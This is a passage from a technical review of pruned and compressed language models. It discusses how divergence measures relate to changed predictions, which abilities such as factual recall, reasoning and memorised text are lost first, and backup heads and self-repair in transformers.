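A KL figure alone doesn't show how many of the model's choices changed. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examines this across 54 model–text pairs, drawn from 19 models and five collections of text. Felicio made 802 altered copies of the models using nine methods, including Wanda, SparseGPT, magnitude pruning, layer removal, quantization and random noise. The original and the altered copy received the same preceding text at every position, and Felicio counted a flip wherever their most likely next tokens differed. Unlike Dutta and colleagues' flips, these can occur where there is no right answer.

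The flip rate was almost equal to the average total variation. The median ratio of the two was 1.05, and for 95% of the copies the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29. If total variation averages 0.10, roughly one in ten of the model's top choices has changed.

KL was harder to interpret. When a disturbance is small, doubling it doubles the shift in the gap between the top two tokens but quadruples KL, so the share of top choices that change grows roughly with the square root of KL. The ratio of that share to the square root of KL ranged from 0.130 to 0.565, depending on the model and text. An average KL of 0.01 could therefore correspond to a change in either 1.3% or 5.7% of top choices.

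Much of this variation depends on how evenly the divergence is spread. Suppose every token in a 100-token text has a KL of 0.01, while in another text of the same length one token has a KL of 1 and the rest have none. Both average 0.01, but taking the square root at each token before averaging gives 0.1 for the first text and 0.01 for the second. Felicio measured the spread by dividing the average of the square roots by the square root of the average. This ratio is 1 if every token diverges equally and falls as the divergence concentrates on a few. It was about 0.38 on arithmetic problems, where the models were nearly certain of most tokens, and 0.75 on ordinary text.

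This measure helps distinguish two of the explanations of what the deleted weights did, that they mattered on rare inputs and that they contributed a little on almost all inputs. On a further collection of computer code, deleting half the weights spread the divergence more evenly than the other kinds of compression did. This suggests that at least part of the damage came from losing many small contributions, although rare failures could also occur.

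Felicio also registered predictions before collecting new data. The ratio between flips and total variation held for all eight models on code, while three predictions about KL failed for at least half of them. In a later test on three new models, the ratio fell to about 0.91 for one model on code, so the regularity has exceptions. The study mostly covers compression without retraining, and the ratio may not hold for heavily retrained models such as those BEST produces.

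### The examples on which pruned models disagree

The answers that pruning changes may have something in common. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) studied pruning-identified exemplars (PIEs), the inputs on which pruned and unpruned models disagree. They used two kinds of text classifier, BERT, which is a transformer from 2018, and an older recurrent network. They tested eight pruning methods on four datasets, removing between 20% and 99% of the weights. For each setting, they trained 30 copies from different random starting points and combined their predictions by vote, so that no single training run would decide whether an input counted as a PIE.

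One dataset asks whether a sentence follows from another. With the method that preserved accuracy best overall, the share of PIEs for BERT grew as follows:

| Weights removed | 20% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that are PIEs | 3% | 5% | 8% | 13% | 28% |

In some disagreements, the pruned model was wrong. Given "A woman is painting a mural of a woman's face", the unpruned model correctly concluded that a woman is painting, but the pruned model classified that claim as a contradiction. In other cases the unpruned model made the mistake. Given a description of seven people rafting down a river, it concluded that they were in a yellow boat, while the pruned model correctly answered that this could not be determined from the description.

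Tropeano and colleagues found that pruning reduced accuracy far more on PIEs than on the data as a whole. This is partly true by definition, because the votes of the pruned and unpruned models differ only on PIEs, so any change in the vote's accuracy has to come from them. A more informative result is that even the unpruned models were usually less accurate on PIEs. PIEs also made up a large share of the training examples that were hardest for the classifiers to fit early in training, which Tropeano and colleagues treat as the most influential ones. The texts differed only slightly from the rest. For BERT on the sentence dataset, PIEs were up to 2% longer and contained up to 6% more difficult words, averaged across the pruning methods.

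The results show that pruning can do uneven damage and that harder inputs are more vulnerable. They come from classifiers much smaller than current language models, and from models that researchers trained during or after pruning. They also do not establish whether the harder inputs depended on the deleted weights or were simply borderline cases that any disturbance might have changed.

### When the average is the right measure

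The average score is often the right measure for an engineer who wants to know how many more errors a smaller model will make. If the test text resembles what customers will send, a gain on one question compensates for a loss on another. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when the test closely matches the intended use, and that flips (answers that change from right to wrong or wrong to right) are only a warning.

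Distance from the original can even mislead an engineer about how well a compressed model performs. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, compared KL with test scores for 28 quantized versions of one model and 41 of another. Across all versions, higher KL went with lower scores (rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86). Among the versions closest to the originals, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither distinguishable from chance. KL still tracked how many answers had changed, but not whether they had changed for the better. Felicio reports that magnitude pruning and Wanda, applied to the same model, produced the same KL on arithmetic problems and nearly the same flip rate, but accuracy fell by 33.3 points with magnitude pruning and rose by 4.8 with Wanda.

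Many flips also happen when a model's top two options are nearly tied. Dutta and colleagues found that answers changed more often in such cases, and *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) found the same pattern in compressed versions of a small decision-making model. In Felicio's study, low-precision arithmetic left the top two tokens exactly tied at a median of 1.16% of positions, so some flips reflect little more than rounding. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used Wanda to prune half the weights of Qwen3-8B. On questions that the pruned model could still answer from a list of options but no longer without one, the first token of the correct answer had typically slipped only to third or fourth place. Such flips are poor evidence that pruning has erased knowledge, although the particular abilities that pruned models lose need separate tests.

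Felicio proves that a small change in the model's probabilities can flip its top token only at a near-tie. If the original model prefers its top token to the runner-up by a margin $\delta$, a flip requires a total variation of at least $\delta/2$ at that position. Overturning a preference of 0.9 to 0.1 therefore takes a total variation of at least 0.4. If the average over a text is 0.01, at most 2.5% of positions can have moved that far. This protects most confident choices, but ruling out such a reversal at even 1 position in 10,000 would require an average below 0.00004.

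These replies support step 1 of the small-core argument and a modest version of step 2, that the model doesn't need the deleted weights to maintain its average performance on text like the test text. They don't show that the weights were unused, because if pruning flips a near-tie, the deleted weights must have contributed at least a little. Near-ties also don't explain the failure in the opening calculation, where the correct token's probability fell from 90% to 1 in 3,000.

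Even if the total variation between the original and pruned models were zero on every input, step 3 would still be unproven, because a backup mechanism could be producing the same probabilities in place of the deleted weights.

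## Which abilities pruned models lose first

Pruning weakens some abilities long before others. Models have usually begun to lose factual recall by the time 40% of their weights are removed, but they can often still answer questions from a passage in the prompt after losing 60%. The early failures are evidence that at least some of the deleted weights were doing something, since removing weights that did nothing wouldn't weaken any ability.

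### Facts from memory and facts in the prompt

A language model can answer a question using what it learned in training or information in the prompt. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) used four kinds of task to separate the two. A closed-book question, such as who wrote the novel *The Eagle Has Landed*, comes without a supporting passage. An open-book question adds a passage that names the author, Jack Higgins. The model might still answer from memory, so an overriding question supplies a passage with a made-up answer, and only that answer counts as correct. In the fourth kind of task, the prompt contains 32 examples of a randomly generated rule, which the model can't have learned in training. Each example is a list of four whole numbers with a label, and the model has to label a new list.

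Jin and colleagues used SparseGPT to prune two OPT and two LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters. They recorded how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value (from 60% to below 57%, for example).

| Task | What the prompt supplies | Highest sparsity within the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | question only | 30% |
| WebQuestions | question only | 40% |
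| TriviaQA (subset) | question and passage | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions | question and passage | 60% |
| DisentQA | question and false passage | 70% |
| Linear rule | 32 examples | 60% |
| Small neural network as the rule | 32 examples | 60% |
| Decision tree as the rule | 32 examples | 70% |

Some of the figures for the lower rows may overstate how much pruning those abilities can withstand. A model that has lost the true answer may be more likely to accept a false passage, and a pruned OPT-30B scored 9.7% better than the original on the overriding questions. The linear rule has only two labels, so guessing scores 50%. A fall from 70% to 66.5% would stay within the 5% limit but remove more than a sixth of the model's advantage over guessing. Neither problem affects the gap between the closed-book and open-book questions.

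The same gap appears in unpruned models. Meta trained the OPT models on the same amount of text, so Jin and colleagues could compare them by size. Replacing the 30-billion-parameter model with the 13-billion one lowered closed-book accuracy by more than 5%. On open-book questions, even the 6.7-billion model lost no more than 5%. Fact recall therefore seems to need more weights than reading does, whether a model is pruned or trained small.

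Jin and colleagues conjecture that the number of parameters needed to store facts grows with the number of independent facts, whereas a model can use the same machinery to learn from any prompt. Research on rare facts is consistent with this. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Kandpal and colleagues that accuracy on rare facts rises linearly with the logarithm of model size ($R^2 = 0.98$ in one family of models). That result concerns models trained at different sizes, so to show that pruning removes rare facts first, researchers would have to sort facts by how often they occur in the training text and test each group after pruning.

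The weights involved in recall are also spread unevenly. Jin and colleagues pruned either the MLPs or the attention layers of LLaMA-13B, and found that removing 60% of the MLP weights lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights. The comparison is uneven because the MLPs in this model contain about twice as many weights as the attention layers. But on the linear rule, the two kinds of layer appeared equally important despite the same imbalance.

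On the small-core argument, facts are a large collection of rare behaviours, and a model can lose many of them with little effect on its average loss. Jin and colleagues also interpret their results as support for a small core, and describe the set of weights responsible for learning from the prompt as remarkably small. But that set is 30% to 40% of a very large model. SparseGPT had also adjusted those weights, so the experiment doesn't show that they are responsible for learning from the prompt in the original model.

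### Rare words

In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) tested whether pruned models lose grammatical information. They pruned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, reset the remaining weights to their initial values and retrained the network. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal vectors, to identify each word's part of speech. Removing up to 60% of the weights raised the model's loss only slightly, and probe accuracy generally fell only as the loss rose. Accuracy fell more for words that were rarer in the model's training text.

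This could mean that pruning had damaged the model's representations of rare words. It could also mean that pruning had damaged the representations of all words about equally, and that the probe had been trained on enough examples of the common ones to compensate. To distinguish these explanations, Nikoulina and colleagues separately counted how often each word occurred in the model's training text and in the probe's. Results for words that were common in the probe's text held up well until 40% of the weights had been removed, even if the words were rare in the model's text. Results fell more for words that were rare in the probe's text, and up to 60% sparsity it made little difference how common those words were in the model's text. Only at 70% were results clearly worse for words that were rare in both.

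The damage specific to rare words appeared late, and much of the earlier pattern came from the probe. The networks were also small and fully retrained, so the study is weak evidence about what Wanda or SparseGPT removes from a large model.

### Knowledge in different languages

The calibration text for Wanda and SparseGPT is usually English. Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, tested whether calibration text in another language preserves a model's abilities in that language. They removed half the weights from versions of Llama 3 and the multilingual Aya 23, calibrating with text in seven languages.

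The table gives results in German for Llama 3 8B after pruning with SparseGPT. The questions are closed-book, and the F1 score measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

| Calibration language | German perplexity | F1 on German questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 10.7 | 27.0 |
| German | 13.6 | 10.3 |
| English | 17.0 | 8.6 |
| Swahili | 17.6 | 7.6 |
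| Chinese | 18.1 | 10.4 |

Calibrating on German text gave by far the best perplexity, but on the questions it did no better than calibrating on Chinese text. With either pruning method and any calibration language, the model's F1 score on English questions also fell, from 38.6 to between 18 and 23, and that of Aya 23 8B fell from 32.1 to between 15 and 20. The loss of factual recall that Jin and colleagues found in 2023 therefore also occurs in newer models, and it is severe at 50% sparsity.

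Kurz and colleagues suggest that pruning keeps the dominant features of a language and loses subtler features that are shared between languages and support knowledge and reasoning. This is plausible because both methods use squared error, in which a large and frequent part of the signal counts for much more than a faint one. If a fact depends on a faint signal, either method can discard that signal with almost no increase in error.

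The results for reading are worse than those of Jin and colleagues. On Belebele, a multiple-choice test with the relevant passage in the prompt, the unpruned Llama 3 8B scored 66.1% in German. With half its weights removed, it scored at most 54.3% when the pruning was calibrated on text in a single language. The baselines are not entirely reliable, since the unpruned model scored lower in English than every pruned version. Still, the finding that reading survives 50% or 60% sparsity comes from English tests of models released by early 2023, and may not hold for other languages or newer models.

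### Difficult tasks and small weights

Yin and colleagues' junk DNA hypothesis is that difficult tasks depend on small weights. To test it, they needed to vary difficulty while changing little else. With Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on LLaMA, they changed the number of options in a multiple-choice question, the length of the passage containing an answer, and the number of solved examples in the prompt. They also compared different tasks, counting a task as harder if the model fell further short of human performance.

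Removing the smallest 10% to 15% of weights usually did little harm on the easier versions of the tasks. With five solved examples in the prompt, removing up to 14% had no effect on accuracy, but with no examples it did. The same deletion did more damage as the tasks became harder. The pattern also held for the pruning methods Wanda and SparseGPT, which helped more on easy tasks than on hard ones.

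Part of this pattern may come from the way Yin and colleagues measured damage. They divided each fall in accuracy by the original accuracy, which makes the same fall look larger on a hard task. Vicuna-13B scored 78.35% on the easiest of three tasks and 36.40% on the hardest. A loss of three percentage points would count as about 4% on the first and 8% on the second. This problem affects comparisons within one task less when the original scores are close.

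Yin and colleagues also claim that the damage is irreversible, and the experiment behind this claim is more informative than the label. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, meaning that they trained it further on a particular task, in four ways:

- with all weights free to change;
- with the small weights frozen at their original values;
- with the small weights deleted for good;
- with the small weights deleted but free to grow back.

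Networks that started with the original small weights did better than those that had lost them, even when the lost weights could grow back during fine-tuning. On three simpler tasks, freezing 90% of the weights made no difference to accuracy. So the small weights were useful for their existing values, and being able to adjust them mattered much less. This is good evidence that they were not idle. But fine-tuning on one task supplies far less information than the original training, so the result doesn't show that the loss would remain after longer retraining on varied text.

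### Long chains of reasoning

Since 2024, developers have trained reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. Small errors matter more in these models because they accumulate. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps, each step is right 99% of the time, and the model never corrects a mistake. The model then reaches the right answer $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%, of the time. If pruning lowers per-step accuracy to 98%, that falls to about 36%. Perplexity doesn't measure this accumulation because the model is given the correct preceding text at every position, so a mistake at one token doesn't affect the next.

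*To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) tests pruned reasoning models on problems that the unpruned versions solved. One of the models is a version of Alibaba's Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. With half its weights removed, it still solved 59% of these problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. In 18% of cases it did not finish, and in 23% it finished with a wrong answer. The unfinished answers often repeat themselves. With 70% of their weights removed, the Qwen-based models went from making progress to repeating themselves three to six times as often as the unpruned versions.

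Runaway answers also cancel some of the savings that pruning is meant to bring. *OBC-Prune* (2026) reports that another Qwen-based model, with seven billion parameters, took 8.5 minutes to run through 500 mathematics problems before pruning. It took 35.3 minutes after Wanda removed 40% of its weights, using ordinary web text for calibration.

Performance on difficult tasks can survive light pruning when the method is better than deleting the smallest weights. In 2023, Yin and colleagues found that removing even the smallest 10% to 20% of weights could seriously damage performance on some difficult tasks. But in *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025), models stayed close to their original mathematics scores after SparseGPT removed 20% of their weights, whatever the calibration text.

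### Memorised text

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, studied how often this still happens after removing attention heads that a benchmark suggests the model doesn't need. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model, given the first 16 tokens and always choosing the most likely next token, produced the following 16 exactly. They repeated the test with 32 and 50 tokens.

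To choose the heads, they gave each one a switch and left the model's weights unchanged. They then trained the switches on Wikipedia text to minimise

$$\max(0,\; L_{\text{pruned}} - L_{\text{original}}) + \lambda \sum_h s_h$$

where $L$ is the loss, $s_h$ is a number between 0 and 1, and head $h$ stays on if $s_h$ is above 0.5. The first term penalises any rise in loss and the second penalises every head that stays on. Nothing in the formula refers to memorised text. As a control, they removed the same number of heads at random, five times for each model.

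| | GPT-2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads kept | 471 of 1,200 | 628 of 1,024 | 650 of 1,024 |
| **Perplexity on Wikipedia text** | | | |
| Original | 10.08 | 7.56 | 6.90 |
| Chosen heads removed | 9.16 | 7.32 | 6.73 |
| Random heads removed | 146.82 | 18.30 | 17.20 |
| **Memorised sequences (16 tokens)** | | | |
| Original | 5,590 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Chosen heads removed | 315 | 4,726 | 4,221 |
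| Random heads removed | 140 | 5,365 | 4,905 |

Removing 61% of GPT-2-XL's attention heads slightly improved its predictions of Wikipedia text, but the model could no longer reproduce 94% of the training sequences it had memorized. The removed heads had been helping it recite training text, an ability the prediction benchmark did not measure.

The random removals are a useful comparison because they also stopped most of the recitation, but they damaged the model's predictions in general. In the two Pythia models, removing the chosen heads stopped more of the 16-token recitations than removing random ones, while perplexity improved. General damage therefore can't explain the result. (For GPT-2-XL, the random counts are identical in a second experiment that removed fewer heads, so at least one set is probably a mistake.)

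A sequence counts only if all 16 tokens are right, so the count could fall from 5,590 to 315 without the model forgetting 94% of the text. If, at each token, 84% of the sequences that were still correct stayed correct, only about 6% would be correct after all 16 ($0.84^{16} \approx 0.06$). Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found that on memorised text, pruning roughly halved the gap between the pre-softmax scores of the model's top token and the runner-up, from 7.68 to 3.86. On other text the gap narrowed only from 2.02 to 1.76. The removed heads had apparently been strengthening predictions that the rest of the network still made, though by a smaller margin.

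No small group of heads seems to hold the memorised text. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained the switches on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they got a different set of heads. Removing that set also stopped most of the recitation and barely changed the LAMBADA scores. They report each pruned model's performance only on the benchmark that guided its pruning, so the models may have lost abilities that neither benchmark measures.

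The surviving heads also changed their behaviour, although their weights stayed the same. The entropy of a head's attention measures how widely that attention spreads over the earlier text. On memorised text, the entropies of all 1,200 heads of GPT-2-XL summed to 1,528 before pruning, and those of the 471 survivors alone summed to 1,664 afterwards. Since entropy is never negative, the survivors' total before pruning was at most 1,528, so they must have spread their attention more widely overall than before. This is a direct problem for step 3 of the small-core argument, because a researcher who described these heads in the pruned model would misdescribe what they did in the original, even without any retraining.

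An earlier study of simpler pruning, *Pruning as a Defense* (Gupta, Waghela and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern. The researchers deleted the smallest weights from five Pythia models and tested whether the models could still complete passages from their training text. In the 12-billion-parameter model, averaged over cuts of 35% and 45%, the share of passages it could complete fell from 2.2% to 1.4%, while perplexity rose from 7.42 to 8.20. Pruning only the attention layers reduced the share to 0.8% but raised perplexity to 10.79. The study had no random control, and a model that predicts worse in general will also recite less. Several entries in its detailed tables also look like typing errors, so it adds only modest support.

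### How much depends on the pruning method

The losses could reflect poor choices of which weights to delete. For reasoning models, the calibration text matters a great deal. In *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, SparseGPT removed half the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The pruned model solved 35.6% of the mathematics problems after calibration on web text, 49.6% after calibration on prompts alone and 66.4% after calibration on the original model's own reasoning. In separate tests reported in *OBC-Prune*, the same model scored 80.2% without pruning.

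No single calibration text works best in every case. When *OBC-Prune* used Wanda to remove 40% of the weights of the seven-billion-parameter model, the model scored 63.4% with calibration on reasoning text and 70.2% with calibration on web text. The paper's proposed method, which takes account of the outcomes of the model's answers, raised the score to 86.2%, close to the unpruned model's 88.6%. At 50% sparsity, the smaller model scored only 52.4% with the same method, far below its original score.

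Much of the damage to reasoning at moderate sparsity is therefore avoidable, but the loss of factual recall seems harder to avoid. Jin and colleagues found that recall failed first with both SparseGPT and Wanda, and also in small unpruned models. Kurz and colleagues saw large losses with every calibration language. Better methods may raise the sparsity at which recall begins to fail, but the model would still have to store many separate facts in fewer weights.

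Sensitivity to calibration text also weakens step 2 of the argument. If SparseGPT can safely delete a weight when the test is web text but not when it is mathematics, then the claim that the model did not need that weight is true only for a particular test. Explaining the whole model would require a single set of weights that passes every test.

### Hidden and erased abilities

An ability that disappears after pruning may still be present in the surviving weights. Wen and colleagues found signs of this, as the correct answer had often dropped only to third or fourth place in the model's ranking. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) restored much of the lost performance in mathematics and programming by fine-tuning Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters after pruning them. In one case, models pruned by 10% or 15% ended up better at programming than one pruned by 5%, so the final score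 did not simply reflect how much had been removed.

Other results suggest that retraining restores some abilities better than others. In *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025), fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored next-word prediction better than question answering. *PASER* (2025), a method for choosing the text used to retrain a pruned model, improves most abilities but can't fully restore some of them. The paper's explanation is that pruning destroyed the structure those abilities depended on. They might instead need more training or different text.

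When retraining returns a pruned model to its original score, the ability may have been hidden in the remaining weights, or the model may have learned it again. These possibilities are easier to tell apart with facts than with mathematics. Researchers could retrain a pruned model on one set of facts and test it on an unrelated set. If the model could again name Jack Higgins as the author of *The Eagle Has Landed* after training on facts that gave no clue to the answer, the surviving weights must have kept that information.

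Something similar happens when researchers try to make a network forget a concept. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), a small network recovered an erased concept after training on unrelated examples. The training moved the relevant weights almost exactly along the line from their values after erasure toward their original values. A pruned network can't recover in quite this way if its deleted weights must stay at zero, so the comparison shows only that failing a test is poor evidence of erasure.

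Retraining experiments also need an unpruned model that has had the same extra training. *Sparse but Not Simpler* included one in its study of image models. After one form of retraining, models pruned to sparsities of up to 70% differed from the original in their predictions about as much as the retrained unpruned model did. Without that comparison, a researcher could mistake an effect of the extra training for the recovery of a lost ability.

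Hidden abilities give the small-core argument only limited support. If a pruned model still stores a fact but can't produce it without retraining, the deleted weights helped the original model produce it. Explaining the surviving weights might show where the fact is stored, but not how the original model used it to answer.

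## Redundant parts and backup mechanisms

An ability that survives pruning may still have come partly from the deleted weights. Suppose a network combines two parts, $a$ and $b$, by the rule

$$\text{output} = \min(1,\; a + b)$$

and both equal 1 on some input. The output is 1. If a researcher sets $a$ to zero, the output is still 1, and the same goes for $b$. If the researcher sets both to zero, the output falls to 0. Each part is sufficient and neither is necessary. Separate tests would make both look useless, although the output depends entirely on the pair. A part can be removable without being unused.

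### Copies, backups and rescaling

In this example, $a$ and $b$ are parallel copies that both contribute all the time, and the ceiling at 1 hides the surplus. Softmax puts a similar ceiling on a language model's predictions, since no probability can exceed 1. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens. Two heads each add 5 to the correct token's logit, which is its score before softmax, and the other token's logit is zero. The correct token then has a probability of 99.995%. Deleting one head lowers this to 99.3% and raises the loss by only 0.007. Deleting both lowers it to 50% and raises the loss by 0.69, about a hundred times as much.

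To turn $b$ into a backup, let $b = 1 - a$, so that it contributes 0 while $a$ is present and 1 when $a$ is deleted. Deleting either part alone still has no effect, while deleting both still removes their whole contribution. Deletion tests can't distinguish a backup from a copy, so a researcher has to measure what $b$ contributes while $a$ is still there.

A network can also partly offset a deletion without any spare part. Before the final matrix converts the residual stream into logits, a transformer normalises the stream, dividing it by a number proportional to its length. Suppose the stream ends as the vector (3, 4), two heads each contribute 2 to the second coordinate, and the answer's logit is that coordinate divided by the vector's length. Deleting one head halves the coordinate, but the logit falls only from 0.8 to about 0.55 because the vector also gets shorter.

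| | Vector | Length | Answer's logit | Logit if the divisor stayed at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| One head deleted | (3, 2) | 3.61 | 0.555 | 0.4 |
| Both heads deleted | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting one head would lower the logit by 0.4 if the divisor stayed fixed. But deletion also shortens the vector, which makes the divisor smaller, so the logit falls by only 0.245. Rescaling alone offsets about 39% of the expected drop. It also makes the heads look less important than they are, since their separate effects add up to 0.49 but deleting both lowers the logit by 0.8.

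This kind of repair is limited because rescaling divides every logit by the same number, which can't change their order. It can reduce the fall in one token's score, but it can't put the answer back ahead of a rival token if the deletion has reversed their order. If the first coordinate gives the rival's score, the answer leads by 0.8 to 0.6 in the intact model, and the rival leads by 0.832 to 0.555 in the damaged model.

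### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the best-known backups in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of the indirect object task that Faumi and Sumanathilaka later used to test pruned models. In the sentence about Mary and John, the right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The score is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. Over more than 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small scored 3.56 on average and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

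Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, and others steer later heads away from the repeated name. Three "name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. To check that they had found every name mover, the researchers knocked out all three at once by replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name comes next but removes the information about which name it is. The score fell by only 5%.

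After the knockout, other heads began to supply the name. Wang and colleagues picked the eight that then had the largest direct effect on the score and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two mostly copied the wrong one. Some of these heads may therefore be closer to weak copies that work alongside the name movers than to spares that stay idle until needed.

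Ordinary ablation tests are poor at finding backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's heads, excluding the three name movers, by the effect of ablating each one alone. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.60, where 0.50 is chance. Ranking the heads instead by how much their effects grew once the name movers were removed raised that probability to 0.94. This method works well when a researcher already knows which primary heads to remove.

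### Self-repair in larger models

A component's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to a token's logit. Its total effect also includes the response of every later layer. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that, for most prompts and layers in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind, ablation did less damage than the loss of the direct effect alone would cause. If later layers relied on the ablated component and broke without it, ablation would usually do more damage than that.

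*The Hydra Effect* tested a language model on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The researchers replaced the output of one attention layer or MLP with its output on a different prompt and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. In some cases a later attention layer began to contribute more to the answer. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top token, lowered it less after the replacement.

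These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit to the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the size of the response. Almost all of the response at that layer came from the MLPs, so it occurred mainly because they lowered the answer's logit less, with little contribution from replacement heads.

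Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

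Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the later layers restored almost nothing, and sometimes they overcorrected, leaving the correct token with a higher logit than before the deletion. An average of 70% repair could therefore include tokens on which the model fully recovered and others on which the correct token's logit fell by the head's full direct effect.

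Normalisation accounted for part of the repair. For a head in the last layer, with no attention or MLP layer after it, Rushing and Nanda give the change in the logit as

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $S$ is the normalisation divisor before ablation and $S'$ is the divisor afterwards. In the worked example, $S/S'$ is $5/3.61$, or 1.387. The first term is 0.309 and the second is −0.555, which gives the fall of 0.245. Across many layers of the models, rescaling restored about 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that effect was largest. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication, since they had to cap the percentages at 0 and 100 to keep extreme values from dominating the average.

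Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to small groups of MLP neurons. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, leaving a net contribution of $0.3x$. If a researcher ablates the head, the neuron may stop subtracting, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. They call this anti-erasure. For one head in LLaMA-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the final MLP made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved changed with the prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most active in the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

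### Components that stop opposing the answer

Anti-erasure gives the same result as a backup in a simple deletion test, but it needs no replacement. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of what researchers call self-repair works this way. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons supplied over half of the signal for the verdict. The researchers turned this signal down gradually, using a scale $\lambda$ that runs from 1 (the intact model) through 0 (no information about the verdict) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). For each later unit $r$ (a neuron or a similar direction in the weights), they fitted the line

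$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

where $E_r$ is the unit's contribution to the correct verdict, and the intercept $\mathrm{own}_r$ and slope $\gamma_r$ are constants. Of the 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. For 52 of these the slope was negative, so their contribution rose as the original signal weakened. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the results at two values that the researchers had held back. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the response they checked. That doesn't contradict the larger share on ordinary text, because replacing a signal with its opposite need not shorten the residual stream.

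A straight line is evidence against a backup that stays off until the original signal is nearly gone, but it doesn't show that the unit was active in the intact model. For example, if $\mathrm{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$, the unit contributes nothing at $\lambda = 1$ and 1 at $\lambda = 0$, so it is still a backup, but one that comes on gradually.

Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the high share of negative slopes may not hold for other units. They also tried the method on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, and all seven slopes were negative. That supports their explanation for some of the backup heads, but the other three did not fit it.

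*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured several forms of repair together on the same task. It separated the heads that retrieve the right name from "copy-suppression" heads, which lower the name's logit after it has been retrieved. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Reduced suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, changes in the other heads and MLPs for 0.51, and normalisation for most of the rest. Both explanations therefore apply to the same model, although the 0.51 is a net figure and may also include some reduced opposition.

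They then compared Pythia models of different sizes, ablating enough retrieval heads in each to remove the same direct contribution.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution removed (logits) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Change in the final score | about +0.05 | about −0.38 |
| Damage left after suppression weakened | about 27% | nearly 90% |
| Share of the remaining damage offset by other heads | about 80% | about 9% |

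(The last row comes from a separate test that removed about 0.8 logits.) The smaller model more than repaired the damage, while the larger one repaired only about a quarter of it. The larger model repaired less because it had less suppression to release. In the intact models, suppression removed only 0.2 logits in the larger one, compared with about 1.1 in the smaller one.

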